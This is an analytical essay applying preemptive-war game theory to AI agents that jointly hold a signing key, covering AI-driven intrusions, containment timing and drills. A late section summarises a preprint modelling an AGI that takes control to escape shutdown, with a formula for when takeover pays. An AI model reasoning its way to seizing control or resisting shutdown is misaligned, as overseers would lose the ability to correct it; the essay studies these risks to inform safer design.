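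Even with these corrections, the figures so far seem to favour the attacker. But researchers who study the offense-defense balance in computer security doubt that a single number can describe it. Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) argues that the balance makes sense only for particular adversaries with particular goals, and that it depends heavily on how well each organisation manages complex technology. Slayton examined Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and concluded that it very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran.

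The balance may also shift as both sides invest more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models attackers and defenders who search the same software for flaws. At first, extra effort on both sides helps the attackers, who find more flaws that the defenders have missed. Once both sides search hard enough, the defenders find almost every flaw worth finding, and further effort helps them instead. AI that makes searching easier for everyone could therefore favour attackers at first and defenders later, so the trend in breakout times is a poor guide to the long run.

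Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might affect each. He found that AI would improve some aspects of attack and defence, hinder others and leave some unchanged. He thinks it is probably neither feasible nor desirable to define a single balance between the two. People use "balance" to mean several things, including the cost of an attack, the damage it does and the power it gives one side to coerce the other. Even estimates of what offensive operations cost differ by six orders of magnitude.

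These objections count against the general claim that AI favours attackers. They count less against estimating π, which concerns one asset, a few known partners and a single outcome. But they mean a designer should be wary of using an estimate based on other people's networks.

There is also evidence that AI agents are much better at breaking in than at taking full control. Of the 440 PaperCut installations that GreyNoise found compromised, the attacker collected credentials from 280 and more sensitive system secrets from 147. It gained full control at only 12 of the 395 organisations it identified, or about 3 percent. The rest can't all be counted as failed attempts, because the attacker did not follow up every break-in promptly. In at least one other case, a firewall stopped the attack.

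Laboratory tests show a similar pattern. Ensign InfoSecurity, a security company, tested ten advanced AI models in 2026, and all ten broke into its test system, a task that Ensign itself called trivial. At least half then struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently, according to The Straits Times. Horizon3, which sells automated security testing, found that 21 AI models fell for decoys such as fake login details 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for human hackers. Some of the models fell for them more than 90 percent of the time. These results also need independent confirmation, because a company that sells defences benefits from finding that attackers have a weakness as well as from finding that they are fast.

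The DIVD attack was clumsy too. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) reports that DIVD called it "loud and very very messy" and said the agent had interfered with its own attack. DIVD had also divided its network into segments, which helped keep the attacker from going deeper.

These weaknesses probably help a defender less against a partner than against a stranger. Ensign's models struggled to steal login details and move between systems, but A does not need to do either. Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, thinks models fall for decoys because they are trained on public material, which lacks each organisation's internal details. A helps run the signing service, so it would know many of those details and might know which credentials were fake. Segmentation could still work, provided no partner has access to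 every segment.

AI can also speed up defence. WATTBA argues that an agent could investigate an alarm in the middle of the night, close a suspicious session and wake an administrator with a clear report. It would also have the advantage of knowing its own network. No measured response time supports this argument, but it addresses the stage that took DIVD 19 hours. Human operators could also shorten that stage. Eurasia Review recommends that they approve safe temporary restrictions in advance, so that nobody has to debate them during an attack, and leave more drastic measures to people who are accountable for them.

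Automatic responses carry a particular risk between partners. If B cancels A's access within a minute of a suspicious key replacement, it may stop a seizure, or it may lock out an honest partner that forgot to give notice. If A also responds automatically to losing its access, a single false alarm could start a contest for control before any human knows about it. An automatic one-hour freeze on all changes of control, including B's own, would gain time without handing the service to either agent.

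### Timing a seizure on the actual system

The partners can measure both times with drills. A tester stages a lockout on a copy of the service, without telling the people and agents who must respond what hour it will happen, and records when each stage ends. The stages are timed separately because a single total would not have shown that DIVD's alarm worked well but its decision process did not. Eurasia Review suggests stopping the clock only at verified mitigation, which here means someone has confirmed that the tester can no longer sign anything or cancel anyone's access.

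The partners can also estimate π without the race model by counting how often the staged lockout succeeds in drills. A few drills give only a rough estimate. If the responders stop ten lockouts out of ten, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, because 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.05. Lowering that upper limit to 5 percent takes 59 drills in which the responders stop every lockout. The partners could run that many in a week if the response is automatic, but could hardly do so if each drill requires waking people at night.

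## Calculating whether seizure pays when every partner's aims are known

Even if A would almost certainly succeed in taking the key, it might do better by sharing, depending on the size of its share and the losses it would suffer in a contest. The calculation is simplest when the partners know each other's aims and agree on the odds.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of a war. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which also undermines an agreement to draw lots for a key. Here he assumes that the states have no secrets and that their motives never change, so misunderstanding cannot explain the war.

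### Fearon's condition

Let the signing service be worth 1, with A holding a share x and B holding 1 − x. The winner of a fight takes the whole service. A wins with probability p_f if it strikes first and p_s if B strikes first. Fighting reduces A's payoff by C_A and B's by C_B, in the same units as the service's value. Both agents are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff.

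If A strikes first, it can expect p_f − C_A. It therefore keeps the agreement only if

x ≥ p_f − C_A.

If B strikes first, it wins with probability 1 − p_s and can expect 1 − p_s − C_B. It keeps the agreement only if 1 − x is at least that much, which rearranges to

x ≤ p_s + C_B.

A division is self-enforcing if both partners would keep to it without anyone making them. Some value of x meets both requirements only if p_f − C_A is no greater than p_s + C_B. No division is self-enforcing, then, if

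p_f − p_s > C_A + C_B.

Suppose each side loses a tenth of the service's value in a contest. If each has an even chance of winning whoever starts, neither gains by starting one as long as A's share is between 0.4 and 0.6. If A wins 55 percent of the contests it starts and 45 percent of those B starts, that range shrinks to 0.45 to 0.55. The earlier estimate was based on a half-hour seizure and a 28-hour response. Under that estimate, if a partner that stops a seizure takes sole control itself, A wins 98 percent of the contests it starts and 2 percent of those B starts. A would then insist on a share of at least 0.88, while B would let it have at most 0.12, so no split would satisfy both.

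Both partners would still rather share than race. If they are equally likely to move first, a race is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each, and an equal share is worth 0.5. But a partner that was sure of moving first would expect 0.88, and neither can credibly promise to forgo that.

Fearon compares this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Meeting every day for years does not help, because strategies such as tit-for-tat, in which a player answers each betrayal in kind, work only if the victim survives to retaliate.

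If a seizure locks the other partner out for good and the service earns the same income every month, a longer partnership multiplies the value of a half share and the value of sole control by the same number, so it does not change which is larger. This assumes that customers stay after a seizure. A longer partnership can help deter seizure if the loser can retaliate elsewhere, for instance because B's company makes a component that A's company needs.

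B would have to aim any such retaliation at A's principal, because a company that can quickly replace its agent loses little if B refuses to deal with that agent again. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which applies Fearon's and Powell's work to AI agents, notes that whoever deploys an agent can easily create or destroy it, and that agents may therefore earn little trust by default.

### What counts as an offensive advantage

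Fearon notes that "offensive advantage" can mean three things, and that only one of them, better odds for the attacker than for the defender, creates the gunslingers' problem.

The phrase can also mean that attacking costs less than defending. AI tools that break into a server for a couple of euros suggest this kind of advantage. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.5 whoever starts, and starting a contest costs either side only 0.02. A needs a share of at least 0.48, and B will let A have up to 0.52. Cheap attacks leave less room for agreement, but some division still satisfies both sides as long as attacking costs something.

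Or it can mean that outcomes become more extreme. Suppose a contest over forty signing machines used to leave each side with between fifteen and twenty-five, but new tools now leave one side with all forty. The average is the same, but a company that cannot survive without updates will like the second gamble much less. Offensive technology of this kind can make fighting less attractive to both sides. Fearon acknowledged that this contradicts the usual view that offensive advantages foster war, and he returned to the question in a draft paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997).

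A four-minute lockout might take few resources, be devastating, and be far more likely to succeed for whichever partner acts first. A designer should assess these three properties separately, because a drop in the resources an attack takes, or a rise in the damage it does, is not by itself evidence that partners can no longer share the chokepoint.

### Powell's version and the effect of more partners

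Powell reaches a similar condition using d, the share of the value that a fight destroys. He writes f for what moving first adds to a side's chance of winning. If A would win with probability p when neither side has the advantage, it wins with probability p + f when it attacks and p − f when B attacks. A accepts its share only if x ≥ (p + f)(1 − d), and B accepts only if 1 − x ≥ (1 − p + f)(1 − d). Adding the two requirements gives 1 ≥ (1 + 2f)(1 − d), so no division satisfies both if

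2f(1 − d) > d.

When a fight destroys a fifth of the value, this happens once 2f exceeds 0.25. The same threshold applies to handing over a piece of the key when the partner giving it up makes the offers. Powell explains that the two problems are alike because holding back weakens A just as a concession would. If A leaves the key alone today, B gets the opportunity to move first, and A's chance of winning drops from p + f to p − f.

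Powell's formula covers two sides. The following extension to n equal partners is a derivation made here from the same assumptions, and it is not a published result. A partner that seizes the service keeps it with probability π and otherwise ends up with nothing, so it can expect π(1 − d). Each partner must receive at least that much to leave the key alone. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, so sharing is stable only if

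nπ(1 − d) ≤ 1.

An equal split satisfies every partner if the condition holds, and no split does if it fails. With two partners, π equals ½ + f, and the condition reduces to Powell's.

| Share destroyed by a fight (d) | Highest safe π, two partners | Three partners | Four partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.556 | 0.370 | 0.278 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.417 | 0.313 |
| 0.4 | 0.833 | 0.556 | 0.417 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

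The signing service, with a π of 0.98, is far outside the safe range for d = 0.2. A seizure is worth 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.784 to A, compared with 0.5 from sharing with B or 0.333 from sharing with B and C. At that π, sharing is stable only if a fight would destroy at least about 49 percent of the service's value with two partners, or 66 percent with three.

Faster containment is a more attractive remedy. Under the race model, if a seizure takes half an hour on average, containment must average no more than 50 minutes with two partners, or about 21 minutes with three, to work. A team that needed 71 minutes to detect, investigate and remove an intruder would be too slow in either case. If a lockout takes four minutes, the limits drop to a little under seven minutes with two partners and a little under three minutes with three.

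A new partner can upset a stable arrangement. Suppose customers have a spare key, so that A has only an even chance of keeping what it takes and π is 0.49. Seizing is then worth 0.392, which is less than a half share but more than a third. When C joins, A is therefore certain to attack, even though nothing about the attack has changed. C might help to stop a seizure, but it would have to cut π substantially, because going from two partners to three lowers the highest safe π by a third.

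Unequal shares are sometimes safer than equal ones. If A would succeed in seizing with probability 0.8 and B with only 0.3, A needs at least 0.64 of the value and B needs 0.24. An equal split would tempt A to seize, but a 70/30 split would satisfy both. The partners could also remove whatever gives A its better odds, which B would probably prefer.

Two of the three partners might act together and divide what they take. They gain only if their joint chance of success, multiplied by 1 − d, exceeds the two thirds they already receive. With d = 0.2, that chance must exceed 0.833, twice the threshold for a partner acting alone. A pair with a 0.98 chance of success would also gain.

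All these thresholds assume that a partner whose seizure fails loses its share. If it instead kept its share of what was left, the highest safe π for two partners would fall from 0.625 to 0.25.

### Which costs deter

A loss deters a partner only to the extent that the partner could avoid it by not seizing the key. A lawsuit against A's company can deter A, and so can losing customers who would have stayed with a shared service. B's lost income does not deter A, however large, unless B can make A pay for it. Damage to the service deters A only in proportion to A's chance of winning the contest, because if A loses, it no longer has the service.

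Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a preprint first posted in December 2025, argues that even the threat of a catastrophe may deter nobody if everyone would suffer it equally. Tan models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do. With probability a, the deployment is safe. The country that deploys first then gets a fraction 1 − S of a prize V, and the other gets S. If the deployment is unsafe, both lose D. The first country also pays an investment cost I. The expected payoffs are:

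first: (1 − S)aV − (1 − a)D − I

second: SaV − (1 − a)D

A country is indifferent between going first and going second when these are equal. The term (1 − a)D is on both sides and cancels, leaving (1 − 2S)aV = I. The severity of the catastrophe, D, therefore doesn't affect which position a country prefers.

The algebra is correct, but it compares only moving first with moving second and omits the case where nobody moves. Tan justifies this by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will press ahead regardless. The model also assumes two identical, risk-neutral players, for whom a catastrophe is equally likely and equally harmful whoever deploys. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that waits survives, so the harm from war does raise the threshold for a first strike. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players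 choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the first mover's advantage.

Either model could fit the signing service, depending on what A expects of B. Suppose any seizure has a one in ten chance of permanently corrupting the devices, which would cost each company five times the value of the service, for an expected loss of 0.5. If A is certain that B will seize the key within the hour, A faces this loss whether it moves first or second, so only the advantage of going first matters. If B would otherwise leave the key alone, seizing is worth 0.784 − 0.5 = 0.284 to A, well below its half share, so the risk of corruption deters A only in this case.

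The risk of corruption can even encourage a seizure. Tan shows that a player that considers itself safer than its rival has an extra reason to go first. If A puts the risk of corruption at 4 percent for its own seizure and 10 percent for B's, moving first reduces its expected loss by 0.3. If each player considers itself the safer one, both have this extra reason. A cost that falls only on the first mover, such as a forfeited deposit, does not cancel out when a player compares seizing first with letting its rival do so.

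### Why preemptive wars are rare

Fearon doubted that many wars have begun because large first-strike advantages made peace impossible. In the pure case, leaders would conclude that one side will always want to attack, however they settle their disputes. He found nobody reasoning like that even in July 1914, when European leaders had great faith in attacking first. They had been at peace with the same weapons until then. They became concerned about the military advantage only late in the crisis, and to the end they weighed it against the political drawbacks of being the attacker.

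The political scientist Dan Reiter also found few cases. According to a Carnegie Council article, his 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* counts only three preemptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND Corporation monograph, describes the 1967 war, in which Israel attacked Egypt and then Syria, as arguably the only unambiguous case.

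The small number is consistent with Fearon's condition, since preemptive wars would be rare if the condition seldom held. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, explains that first-strike advantages rarely outweigh the costs of war. The count also covers only attacks meant to forestall another attack. *Striking First*, for example, excludes Pearl Harbor because Japan struck to clear the way for conquests in Southeast Asia. A count like Reiter's would therefore leave out a partner that seized the key only because sole control was worth more to it than sharing, even though Fearon's condition applies to that partner.

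What matters for the signing service is whether the things that restrained states would restrain software agents too.

Political cost probably carries over in part. A's company has customers, regulators and a reputation, and it cannot use the key for long without revealing who holds it. But when π is 0.98, that cost would have to exceed 0.284 of the service's value to restrain A with two partners, and about 0.45 with three. The agent also has to include the cost in its calculation, and an agent instructed to keep updates flowing may give no weight to a scandal that its company fears.

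The slowness of crises between states applies much less to AI partners. In 1914 the governments had weeks to negotiate. According to *Striking First*, a state facing attack can alert or mobilise its forces instead of striking, which may still deter the enemy or limit the damage. A four-minute lockout leaves little time for similar measures.

The difficulty of reading an opponent's preparations may have different effects at that speed. The Carnegie Council article says preemption is rare because rivals are seldom sure whether the other side is preparing to attack or to defend itself, so they hesitate. But a partner can safely hesitate only if it can survive a wrong guess. *Striking First* adds that aggressors try to hide their plans, and a victim that suspects nothing cannot preempt. Hidden preparations would likewise prevent B from preempting A, but they would make A's own seizure easier.

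States have often been able to survive a first strike. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst, warned that American bombers based near the Soviet Union could tempt the Soviets to strike first, and deterrence theorists concluded that enough weapons had to survive an attack to make it pointless. In 1973 Israel considered attacking Egypt and Syria first, as it had in 1967, but did not, and it still halted their attack. Fearon has argued that countermeasures could thwart the first strikes that superintelligent AI might make possible, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). The signing service has no similar reserve to help it survive a seizure unless customers' devices hold a spare key.

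Uncertainty about outsiders could also restrain a partner. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) considers agents that cannot be sure they know of all the others. It argues that an even chance that one of the unseen agents acts is enough to defeat a case for striking first, unless every other course is known to be fatal. The partners in a signing service have less reason for this caution because they have a list of everyone with credentials.

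A long period without a seizure is also evidence that seizure is not worthwhile. If A and B had run the service for ten years with a four-minute lockout always available, and neither had used it, someone who calculates that seizure is worthwhile should suspect that the calculation omits a drawback. Partners who have run a service for only a few months have little such evidence, and a newly discovered flaw can raise π overnight.

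Fearon preferred the weaker claim that first-strike advantages mostly aggravate other causes of war by narrowing the range of agreements that both sides will keep. That narrowing could affect even partners who are safely under the threshold. With d = 0.2 and π = 0.3, A's share can lie anywhere between 0.24 and 0.76, so the partners can safely argue about money for years. With π = 0.6, sharing is still stable, but only if A's share is between 0.48 and 0.52. If A's company then brings in most of the new customers and asks for 55 percent, agreeing would give B a reason to seize the key.

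## Testing whether fear alone would set off a seizure

So far each partner has known the other's aims. Suppose whoever strikes first wins the key 80 percent of the time, each side loses 0.2 of the service's value in a contest, and the attacker loses another 0.12 through lawsuits and departing customers. Striking first is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.48 to either agent, which is less than a half share, so both keep sharing. But A doesn't know how much B would lose through lawsuits and departing customers. If B's company might care much less about lawsuits, A has to consider how likely B is to attack, and B has to consider the same about A.

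*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a RAND paper, asks whether such fears make each other worse. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) discusses this at greater length, with the example of a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar downstairs at night. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

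### Why suspicion does not always grow

In Schelling's model, each of two players gets a payoff of 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it makes a successful surprise attack, −0.5 if it suffers one, and 0 if both attack. Each player also has a known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps by accident or irrationally. If that probability is 20 percent, one might expect it to grow to 30 or 40 percent as each player takes the other's fear into account.

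Schelling found that fear alone does not set off an attack. With these payoffs, a player does better to hold back as long as the other's probability of attacking by mistake is below 50 percent. If both probabilities are 20 percent, both players hold back and the probabilities stay at 20 percent. If either is above 50 percent, both players attack. Fear of the other's fear does not make an attack more likely, because both players can see whether either has enough reason to start. Schelling notes that if two such players could talk, they could agree informally not to attack, and neither would have a reason to cheat.

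This solution requires each player to know how likely the other is to attack. Fearon points out that in the usual accounts of the security dilemma, states fear each other because they cannot see each other's motives or because those motives can change. A partner's assurances don't reveal its motives, because a partner that plans to seize the key will also claim to be harmless. Threats are similarly hard to believe, because a state that is bluffing will make them too. When Russia's foreign minister warned Germany on 21 July 1914 that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia, Germany's state secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

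Proving an ability can also weaken it. In 1904, Japan could not have convinced Russia of its strength by revealing its war plan without making the plan less likely to work. Likewise, if A shows B exactly how it would detect a lockout, B learns which alarms to avoid.

### The Hobbesian trap

*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of economic models of conflict, describes a game in which each player knows its own cost of attacking, c, but only the range from which the other's is drawn. A player that attacks alone wins with probability 0.5 + θ, where θ is the first-strike advantage, and each side loses φ in a war. If both attack, each is equally likely to strike first.

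Let θ be 0.3 and φ be 0.2, and let each agent value a share of the service in proportion to its size. A's payoffs are then:

| | B shares | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **A attacks** | 0.6 − c | 0.3 − c |

In the race model, an attacker has this 0.8 chance of success if containment takes four times as long as the seizure, for instance two hours when the seizure takes half an hour.

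Let q be the probability that B attacks. If A attacks, it can expect 0.6(1 − q) + 0.3q − c. If it shares, it can expect 0.5(1 − q). A therefore attacks if

c < 0.1 + 0.2q.

A partner always attacks if its cost is below 0.1 and never attacks if its cost is above 0.3. A partner in between is a security-seeker, which attacks only if it thinks it is likely enough to be attacked. For example, if A's cost is 0.12, it attacks once it puts the chance of being attacked above 10 percent.

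Now suppose costs are spread evenly between 0.098 and 0.2985. Only about 1 percent of possible partners are sure attackers. But this 1 percent chance of attack raises the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.102, so partners with costs just above 0.1 attack too. That makes an attack more likely and raises the cut-off again.

| Round of reasoning | Chance of attack from the previous round | Highest cost at which a partner attacks | Share of partners attacking |
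|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.100 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.102 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.104 | 3.0% |
| 12 | 10.8% | 0.122 | 11.8% |
| 50 | 46.1% | 0.192 | 46.9% |
| 100 | 87.6% | 0.275 | 88.4% |
| 116 | 99.8% | 0.300 | 100% |

A partner with a cost of 0.12 joins the attack in round 12, and by round 116 everybody attacks. The rounds are steps of reasoning, so a software agent could work through them all before acting. This is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which each partner is making its best reply to the other. Yet every partner would prefer sharing, worth 0.5, to a contest worth about 0.2 at most.

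Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap. They read Hobbes as believing that most people would stay peaceful if they were sure others would. Because people cannot tell the wicked from the righteous, they have to suspect everyone.

If both partners were known to have a cost of 0.12, a 1 percent chance of an irrational attack would be harmless, as in Schelling's game, because neither would attack if the chance of being attacked were below 10 percent. The trap arises when costs are hidden and varied, so that at each step someone is slightly more nervous than the last partner to give in.

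### What the cascade needs

The cascade depends on every possible partner's cost being below 0.3. If the highest possible cost were 0.31 instead of 0.2985, about 5 percent of partners would never attack, and the cascade would stop with only a sixth of partners attacking.

The cascade also depends on how costs are distributed. It continues only if, whenever the chance of attack reaches some level q, more than a fraction q of partners would attack in response. Suppose 1 percent of partners are sure attackers and everyone else has a cost of 0.2. The others would attack only if the chance of being attacked were above 50 percent, so the cascade stops after the first round. Baliga and Sjöström exclude such clusters by limiting how many partners can have similar costs. With so few sure attackers, their limit requires costs to be spread almost evenly from 0.1 to 0.3. This is a demanding assumption,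 because companies that face the same courts and customers may well have similar costs.

There must also be some chance that a partner is a sure attacker, even if neither A nor B is one. Without that chance, nobody takes the first step, and both sharing and attacking are equilibria. Finally, the partners must agree on the range of costs and trust each other to follow the argument to the end. A partner that stopped after ten rounds would put the chance of attack at about 10 percent.

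In the basic game, the players choose once, at the same time, without communicating. Baliga and Sjöström show that messages or a visible decision not to prepare for war can sometimes improve the outcome.

If C joined and each share fell to a third, about 84 percent of the partners in the example would become sure attackers, provided an attacker's chances and losses stayed the same.

The trap shows that fear alone can cause a seizure, but only under strict conditions, which is consistent with the small number of preemptive wars. Even the First World War is a disputed example, because the historian Fritz Fischer thought Germany wanted to expand, as Baliga and Sjöström note.

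The model also assumes that an attack always leads to a contest. If B might give up the key instead, the game can turn into Chicken. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, analyse a game in which one side can claim more territory and the other can concede. When players would lose little from conflict and gain a lot by moving first, fear can drive the claims. When they would lose a lot from conflict, they make claims because they are not afraid and expect the other side to back down.

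### Separating greed from fear

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008 working paper, published 2010) studies a different kind of uncertainty, in which players know each other's costs but have slightly different estimates of what peace is worth. In the signing service, for example, A and B might forecast next year's income separately.

Let V be the value of continuing to share. Let F be the payoff from attacking a peaceful partner, W the payoff when both attack, and S the payoff from being attacked while still sharing. The model assumes F > W > S. The predatory incentive, F − V, is what an AI gains by attacking a partner that would not have attacked it. The preemptive incentive, W − S, is what it gains by attacking a partner that is going to attack anyway.

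If both partners know exactly what peace is worth, they can sustain it whenever V is at least as large as F. The preemptive incentive doesn't matter, because neither expects an attack. If their estimates differ even slightly, equally placed partners can sustain peace only if

V − F > W − S.

The loss from attacking a peaceful partner must therefore exceed the gain from pre-empting a hostile one. Suppose A's forecast is exactly at the level where A would stop sharing. B's forecast is about equally likely to be slightly higher or slightly lower, so A has to assume an even chance that B will attack. Sharing is still A's better choice at those odds only if the condition holds. The condition applies even when the forecasts are almost perfect and a mistaken attack is very unlikely.

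With the payoffs in the earlier table, V − F is c − 0.1 and W − S is 0.3 − c. The service stays stable if the cost c is above 0.1 when the partners know the value of peace, but c must be above 0.2 when their forecasts differ.

The condition can also tighten the limits from Powell's model, though this calculation appears in neither work. Suppose two equal partners share the service, the winner of a contest takes what is left of the service, and each partner has an even chance of winning if both attack. The highest safe π is then 1/4 + 1/(4(1 − d)).

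| Share destroyed by a fight (d) | Highest safe π when partners know what sharing is worth | Highest safe π when their estimates differ slightly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.556 | 0.528 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.563 |
| 0.4 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

Fear halves the safe range above one half. In the race model with d = 0.2, the partners have about 39 minutes to contain a half-hour seizure, compared with 50 when they know what sharing is worth.

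### Why stronger weapons can make peace less stable

Chassang and Padro i Miquel apply their condition to the case where both sides acquire more weapons, which makes war worse for everyone and so lowers F, W and S. If the players know what peace is worth, more weapons always help keep the peace, because the players gain less by attacking. If their estimates of what peace is worth differ, more weapons can cause a war by making it much worse to be caught unprepared.

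Suppose V is 0.5, F is 0.30, W is 0.20 and S is 0.05. A partner loses 0.20 by attacking a peaceful partner and gains 0.15 by pre-empting a hostile one. The loss is larger than the gain, so peace holds. Now suppose both partners get a tool that can erase the other's backups, which lowers F to 0.28, W to 0.18 and S to −0.05. A partner now loses 0.22 by attacking a peaceful partner, so greed is a weaker motive. But it gains 0.23 by pre-empting a hostile one, and peace fails because the gain now exceeds the loss.

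Extremely destructive weapons can weaken both greed and fear as reasons to attack, because moving first gains little if war ruins both sides whoever starts it. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this is why nuclear weapons may deter war while semi-automatic guns make it more likely. A signing key that destroyed itself whenever the partners fought over it might have a similar effect, but a false alarm would then destroy the key and leave them without the service.

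Unequal strength can also reduce the incentive to pre-empt. If A is much stronger than B, A loses little by waiting for B to move, and B gains little by moving first. But B still needs enough strength to make attacking it unattractive, or A will have reason to attack for gain rather than out of fear.

In the model, an outsider's promise to stop a war after a delay makes war more likely if the players know what peace is worth, because it shortens the suffering that deters an attacker. If their estimates differ, the promise can help prevent war, even if the intervention comes late, because it makes being attacked less disastrous. It helps most when the victim's position keeps getting worse during the war.

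B's losses could keep growing after a lockout, as customers leave and A replaces credentials. A court order that restored sharing after a month would therefore reduce B's fear. It might also reduce A's temptation to lock B out. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, the attacker suffers for as long as the war continues. But a partner that has seized a signing key may be earning extra income from it, which the order would stop.

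### Defences that also protect an attacker

*Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) considers a country that acquires defences while its rival has none. The defences reduce the damage from a surprise attack, so the country has less need to strike first. But they also reduce the damage from the rival's retaliation if the country does strike first.

Which effect is larger depends mainly on how much a country values the future. A defence reduces the damage from surprise once, at the start of a war, but protects an attacker in every later period. Suppose a country values each period at 90 percent of the one before, and its defences don't reduce the rival's gain from attacking first. By the paper's formula, the defences make peace more stable only if they are worth more than ten times as much to the victim of a surprise attack as they are in one period of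 ordinary fighting. At 99 percent, they must be worth more than a hundred times as much.

For example, if A moved the service's only signing hardware into a building that B could not enter, the building would protect A from a surprise lockout but also, if A seized the key, from B's attempts to recover it. A defence that protected only the partner that was attacked would avoid this problem. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that an alliance can work this way if the ally helps only the victim of an unprovoked attack, because the alliance then makes being attacked less harmful without making attacking more attractive.

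Such an alliance requires outsiders to know who attacked first. A customer could promise to accept a spare key from any partner that another had locked out, but the customer would need a log that neither partner could alter. Without one, A could seize the key and claim to be the victim.

### The same game between an AI system and its overseers

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, preprint, January 2026) applies a similar game to an artificial general intelligence and the people who can shut it down. The people either trust the system or try to shut it down first, and the system either cooperates or tries to take control. Mutual trust can be an equilibrium if the system would lose by taking control, but it breaks down if the system would lose nothing.

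The system receives a reward r in each period while it runs. It values each future period at a fraction γ of the one before, and while it cooperates, people shut it down with probability p in each period. Taking control costs C and ends the risk of shutdown. Its gain from taking control is

Δ = −C + γr/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, taking control is worthwhile if C is below 48.75 periods of reward.

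Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, that the chance of shutdown never changes, and that both sides know each other's incentives. Because of these assumptions, the main result concerns greed more than fear. Δ is a predatory incentive, and people act against a system they know would gain by taking over. Saklakov also concludes that people would act first against an aligned system they merely suspect, but the theorem assumes that they know its incentives.

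Saklakov acknowledges that the system could have more incentive to fight if it expected people to act first, but keeps p fixed. Allowing p to change brings back the reciprocal fear. If C is 50 and p is 1 percent, Δ is about −1.3 and the system cooperates. If people become nervous and p rises to 2 percent, Δ rises to about 15, so a system that people previously had no reason to fear now gains by taking control. This result still depends on the takeover being certain to succeed.

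### Less time to tell a fault from an attack

Even partners that are sure of each other's motives can misread an event. Baliga and Sjöström note that when a quick response to an attack is important, there may be no time to clear up a misunderstanding, so a faulty warning system could start a war.

Suppose A does 200 unannounced maintenance jobs a year that B could mistake for the start of a lockout, and B thinks there is a 1 percent chance that A will attempt a lockout that year. B's alarm catches 99 percent of real lockouts and wrongly flags 1 percent of maintenance jobs. It will go off falsely about twice a year, so any given alarm has only about a 0.5 percent chance of being real. That is far below the 10 percent at which a partner with a cost of 0.12 should attack.

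If B had an hour, it could telephone A's company and compare the job with the maintenance schedule. If these checks removed 99 percent of the false alarms and none of the real ones, a remaining alarm would have about a one in three chance of being real. With a four-minute lockout, B has no time for these checks. It has to decide while the chance is still 0.5 percent, or wait and perhaps lose the key.

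If B automatically seizes the key after every alarm, the maintenance jobs alone give it an 87 percent chance of attacking A by mistake within a year. A has to take that risk seriously even if A is certain that B would never attack deliberately.

Schelling found that suspicion could grow between rational players after all when each had a warning system that could miss a real attack or report a false one. In his model, making the system more sensitive reduced missed attacks but increased false alarms. A player that thinks an attack is more likely will usually accept more false alarms. Because a false alarm leads it to attack, it becomes more dangerous to the other player, which then has a reason to make its own system more sensitive.

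Depending on the trade-off between the two errors, the process may settle or get out of control. Even if it settles, both players are worse off than if they had agreed to be less sensitive. Schelling found that two players who were equally likely to attack deliberately and had to use identical systems would prefer to have no warning systems. This assumes that an alarm triggers an attack. If B's alarm only alerted an engineer, a false alarm would do little harm.

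Partners would also struggle to enforce an agreement to be less sensitive to warning signs. As Schelling observes, compliance depends largely on how long each side will wait to be sure in a future emergency, which the other side cannot see. Software could make this easier if it responded by a fixed rule in code that both partners could read, but an agent that judged each case separately would be as hard to check as a human commander.

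Acting faster can also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. Schelling considered players who take turns, each with a small chance of attacking irrationally on every turn. If the game is long enough, the total risk becomes high enough that the first player attacks at once. For example, an agent that makes one decision a minute, with a one in a million chance of attacking by mistake each time, would have about a 10 percent chance of having attacked after 73 days. If the chance of a mistake depends on the number of days rather than decisions, acting faster makes no difference.

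An outsider could cause a false alarm on purpose. Schelling credits Arthur Lee Burns with the point that a third party might provoke a war between two others through an act that either could have committed. An attacker who stole one of A's credentials could use it to cancel some of B's access and trigger B's automatic response.

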